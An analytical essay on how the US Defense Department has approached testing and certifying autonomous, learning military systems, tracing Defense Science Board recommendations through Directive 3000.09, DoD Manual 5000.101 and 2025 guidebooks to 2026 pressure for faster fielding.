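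The Defense Science Board's other proposal was to put a simulator on the machine itself to screen commands. In a robotics contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, operators had used a simulator at their workstations to predict what a robot was doing when the communication link could not keep up. The onboard simulator would run each sequence of commands first, and the machine would carry it out only if the predicted result obeyed a set of rules. The simulator would reject an order to descend to 200 metres over a 300-metre hill, whether it came from a tired operator or an intruder. It could also trigger the erasure of important data and programs if it predicted that the enemy was about to capture the machine.

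This is a form of runtime assurance, which the Pentagon's working group had made a goal in 2015. It suits software that learns because the rules can stay fixed while the planner changes. But the screen depends on accurate predictions. If an onboard simulator used the wrong wind speed, the screen could approve a route that the aircraft does not have the fuel to finish.

### A service record for a machine

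Military personnel judge an unfamiliar colleague partly by rank and service history. The Defense Science Board suggested giving them a similar record of a learning machine's training, so that its behaviour would surprise them less. An operator might see, for example, that one aircraft has flown back through 40 storms and another through none. Alternatively, people and machines could rehearse missions together and learn to predict each other's behaviour.

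An aircraft's history is useful for spotting inexperience, but it is a poorer guide to what the machine has learned, since the same flights in a different order may produce a different planner. An operator responsible for 50 aircraft would also have to keep 50 histories in mind. The board noted that transferring data between copies of a program can be useful. This would give each aircraft broader experience, but if an enemy had mis-trained one aircraft, its data could mis-train the others.

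Because humans learn throughout their careers and others still trust them, the board proposed that research on testing could start from the way the military qualifies people. An aircraft might first qualify to return alone in calm weather over empty land, then in storms, and later under jamming, with regular re-examination. The working group's small study of licensing had explored a similar idea, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes "task-based certifications" among its subjects.

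Examiners can pass a pilot after a short test because they know much about people in general. A pilot who lands well in a crosswind will almost certainly recognise a runway with a shadow across it. The board observed that a machine's reasoning may take "a strikingly different path" from a person's. An autonomous aircraft could pass every bad-weather test and then mistake the shadow for a ditch. The board offered human qualification only as a starting point and did not explain how examiners could make up for this difference.

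### Who gives the verdict

Commercial developers release a basic product, watch people use it, correct it and release it again. The Defense Science Board considered this much better suited to adaptive software than the Pentagon's "strong separation" of developmental and operational testing. It wanted evaluation to continue as part of operators' routine training. Operators would have to spend time shaping their weapons instead of expecting them to "just work" on delivery.

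The separation has a purpose, however, because an evaluator who helps improve a system every week may find it hard to say that it has failed. The board did not discuss this risk in 2016. It asked the operational and developmental test offices to work together on recommendation 3 and did not propose merging them. But it did not say who would independently judge a system whose testing never ends.

In 2024, after Congress requested a study that included the option of a single testing office, the Defense Science Board considered two kinds of merger and rejected both. It worried most that the developmental test office would stop working closely with the teams developing weapons, but it also objected that operational evaluation would lose its independence. The same report recommended continuous testing, which is compatible with rejecting a merger if all testers share their data and a separate group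 judges the results.

That group needs enough people to keep up with the software, because an aircraft whose software changes every week must be judged far more often than one that passes a single operational test before full production. In June 2026 GAO found that the remaining staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation already had more work than they could handle.

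## What testing offices and analysts did after 2016

In Recommendation 3 of its 2016 study, the board asked the operational and developmental test offices for a new way to test software that learns. The operational office issued rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and the developmental office published guidebooks in February and September 2025. The research that preceded these documents was modest, and some of it contradicted the board's view of what tests can prove.

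### Research in 2018

In March 2018 Kris Kearns, who by then led the Autonomy Community of Interest, presented a new version of the *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* that Bornstein had given three years earlier. It put funding for fiscal year 2018 at about $520 million. That figure covered all autonomy research, not just testing, by the services, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and Special Operations Command, and it included "ancillary" projects. Kearns gave no total for testing. But nearly two years after the board found the test methods inadequate, she called dedicated test research a continuing area of low investment, and noted that the group had counted some of it under other headings.

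Three months later Sparrow and colleagues completed their paper for the developmental test office. Their reference list includes neither board study, and they ran no trials. They argued that testers cannot rely on statistics from simulated runs in the way the board had proposed. A sample has to reflect how often each combination of conditions occurs, and nobody is likely to know that for an autonomous system, even when no enemy is involved.

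Suppose the returning aircraft fails once in 10 flights under heavy jamming and once in 10,000 otherwise. If testers assume heavy jamming on 1 percent of flights, they will measure a failure rate of about 1 in 900. If the enemy jams half the flights, the real rate is about 1 in 20. More simulated flights would not correct the first figure, because the error is in the assumption about the enemy. Testers could report the two rates separately only if they already knew that jamming was the condition that mattered.

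Sparrow and colleagues wanted testers to diagnose decisions by recording what happens inside the machine as it perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and selects an action. Their example was a self-driving Uber car that had recently killed a pedestrian. The investigation was unfinished, so they listed possible explanations. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for a plastic bag, misjudged the pedestrian's position, or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the danger but left braking to the driver because its alarms were so often false. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and testers cannot distinguish between them from outcomes alone.

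For systems that keep learning in service, they suggested letting the machine learn but having people examine each new lesson before the machine acts on it. Reviewers would ask whether the lesson helps in the situation that prompted it and whether it does harm elsewhere. For example, an aircraft that has learned to circle until dusk may save fuel near its home base, but near a hostile border it would be within range of enemy missiles. The method suits software that updates overnight but does little for defence against cyberattacks. The paper noted that the department wanted learning systems for that work because threats may change too fast for human control.

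They also warned that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Fifty aircraft with separate planners are hard to test, but if all 50 share one planner, a single fault could bring them all down.

The paper also complicates the board's 2012 proposal to show users the basis of a system's decisions. Sparrow and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Barnes in which people guided a simulated convoy with help from a planning program. One group learned only that the program recommended a new route, a second also saw the reason, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information behind it. The second group performed best. The third had more information than it could use well and tended to rely on the program too much.

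### Retesting under Directive 3000.09

The department's policy on autonomy in weapons is the closest thing it has to a binding rule on retesting. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), came out four months after the board's 2012 report. It made the under secretary for acquisition responsible for research priorities in weapon autonomy, including new test methods. The board had proposed nearly the same task to the same official. But all eight of the directive's references are to other Pentagon policies, and officials had probably begun drafting it before the report came out. The second version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changed the rules for a weapon that has already been through its first operational test.

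| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after the first operational test | Verification and testing of any change | Appropriate verification and testing, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs |
| Method | A regression test of the software | The "best-available" means and methods |
| New operating states | Testing of each one | Tailored testing, as the Director directs |
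| Monitoring in service | Not among the testing rules | The service watches for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests |
| Reprogramming | Not among the testing rules | A test that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data |

Neither set of testing rules mentions learning, so neither makes clear whether changes the software makes to itself count as changes to the system. If they do, the 2012 version would have required a regression test after every adjustment, which is impossible for an aircraft that adapts in flight. The 2023 version is more workable, but it relies on the Director's judgement and sets no minimum for testing.

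The rule on operating states would also miss much of what an aircraft learns. An operating state is the system's current status, such as searching, attacking or returning. A planner can learn to turn for home much earlier without adding a state, so the extra tests for new states would not apply. The reprogramming test shows that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly, but not that they will notice it. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover the surveillance aircraft unless it was armed.

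Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who ran the office in charge of the policy, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the revision, since the department must reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) gave the official reasons as new technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment. Officials did not credit the board with the revision. In an annotated comparison of the two versions, Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, linked a new demand for transparent and explainable technology to the department's ethical principles for AI.

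### Rules for operational testers

Meanwhile, the Director's office sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), which covered "continuously evolving systems" as well as AI and autonomy. Fifteen months later, the office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature there. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, though the operational test office planned to extend it when test procedures for them matured. An aircraft that adjusts its planner according to how well each flight went is using reinforcement learning, one of the main ways software learns from experience. The board had asked for a way to test software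 that learns from experience eight years earlier.

The manual still covers some systems that change, such as a model that engineers retrain as analysts correct the labels on an aircraft's pictures. Test plans must state when and how often models are trained, including during the test itself, and how the changes relate to earlier results. The office also warned that training can be random enough to produce different models from the same data, so a good result for one model does not show that the next will perform well.

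Under the manual, developers and testers share one test dataset so that they score the model in the same way, but testers keep a second set to themselves. This second set must contain no examples from the other sets and must include conditions unlike those in training. Each score that testers report gives developers a little information about the hidden examples, so the set becomes less secret with use, but the manual also provides for enlarging it over time. The board recommended shared datasets in 2016 but did not ask for a hidden one.

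Plans must report accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of the model's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the model finds. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a missile launcher, a model that never reports one is 99 percent accurate but has a recall of zero.

Testing continues after fielding. Programs need a plan for monitoring the system, and testers must detect "data drift", a change in the inputs that can make even a frozen model unreliable. They must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version. But the program manager, who is responsible for delivering the weapon, writes the criteria that trigger a new operational test, and a manager under pressure over cost has a reason to set them high so that fewer tests are required.

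These rules resemble the board's call for testing throughout a system's life, but the manual's references are laws, Pentagon policies and material on AI ethics, and include nothing by the board.

In a March report, CNAS (2025) said that a model's technical scores may not correspond to how well the whole system performs in operations, so testers should keep revising their metrics. It also urged the department to broaden its test safety policies, because the danger to human life is different when nobody is on board the vehicle. The board had reached a similar view of test ranges in 2012, but wanted a model of how the vehicle makes decisions before safety staff gave the vehicle more freedom.

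### The developmental guidebooks of 2025

The developmental test office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and the longer *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025. The second describes 13 challenges and matches them to 29 methods. One challenge is "dynamic learning", the office's term for machine learning that continues while a system is deployed. The guidebook offers advice but assigns no responsibilities, and it states that it "is not a directive".

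It covers machines that act physically in the world but not business systems or decision aids, so it would exclude the logistics software on which the board had suggested trying new test methods. The office also concluded, more plainly than the board had, that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

Four of the recommended methods matter most for a system that learns. The first is continuous testing, in which engineers run automated tests whenever the software changes. It can catch a bad adjustment within hours, but frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose 50 aircraft have separate planners, and each planner fails just often enough to miss the standard. A test designed for 95 percent confidence still gives each one a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at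 least one passes is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The same happens when engineers test successive versions of one planner until a version passes. Testers can guard against this by requiring more evidence for each version, which makes frequent testing slower and more expensive.

With runtime assurance, testers do not have to approve every version of a system, because a separate monitor takes over when the system nears a limit. Suppose an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second heads straight for a border it must not cross. In a 30-degree bank it needs about 440 metres to turn parallel to the border. If the monitor takes two seconds to react, it must take over at least 540 metres from the border. With a tailwind of 20 metres a second, that distance rises to about 890 metres. Testers can check this calculation thoroughly, since it depends on a few measurable quantities and stays the same however the aircraft's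 route planner changes. The monitor does not check the quality of routes inside the border, but a record of its interventions can help testers spot problems with the planner. If interventions rise from 2 in every 100 flights to 10, the planner has probably learned something harmful.

Testing a system after the military has accepted it lets testers examine the current version where troops use it, but they may find faults too late. If a bad adjustment raises the failure rate to 1 in 100 flights, the first failure will take 100 flights on average to appear, and it may be a crash. Scheduled checks in a simulator could find the fault sooner if they include the conditions that cause it.

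Under task-based certification, examiners approve a system for particular jobs, such as returning alone through a storm. A commander can then use it for those jobs before it has mastered the rest. A learning system can change after it is certified, however, and each certificate is evidence only about the version that passed. A single adjustment can put all of an aircraft's certificates in doubt. For example, practice under jamming may make the planner worse in storms, the kind of side effect Sparrow and colleagues wanted reviewers to look for.

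Other methods in the guidebook also resemble earlier proposals. "Cognitive instrumentation" is similar to the internal recording that both the board and Sparrow and colleagues wanted. "Autonomy performance growth curves" resemble an idea from the 2015 workshop, and the isolation of critical code matches advice in the board's 2024 study of testing. The executive summary presents the methods as "best practices based on lessons learned" and credits no earlier study. By 2025 the board, the working group, the workshop and the Institute for Defense Analyses had discussed so many of the same ideas that it is impossible to tell from a resemblance where the office found them.

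### Pressure for faster fielding

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to revise Directive 3000.09 again within 90 days. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI to military needs. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. It is unclear whether the department met it.

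Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth asking how the department would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses" testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a detailed Senate bill and a less detailed House version, which would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion. In July, Tan's (2026) *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the policy's definitions instead of replacing them.

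Faster deployment does not require weaker testing. Automated tests could shorten the wait for a routine software update, and a fixed safety monitor could reduce the number of versions that people must approve. But under the 2023 rules, the Director decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs. The Director needs staff who understand the software to make that decision, and the office has had far fewer staff since the May 2025 cuts.
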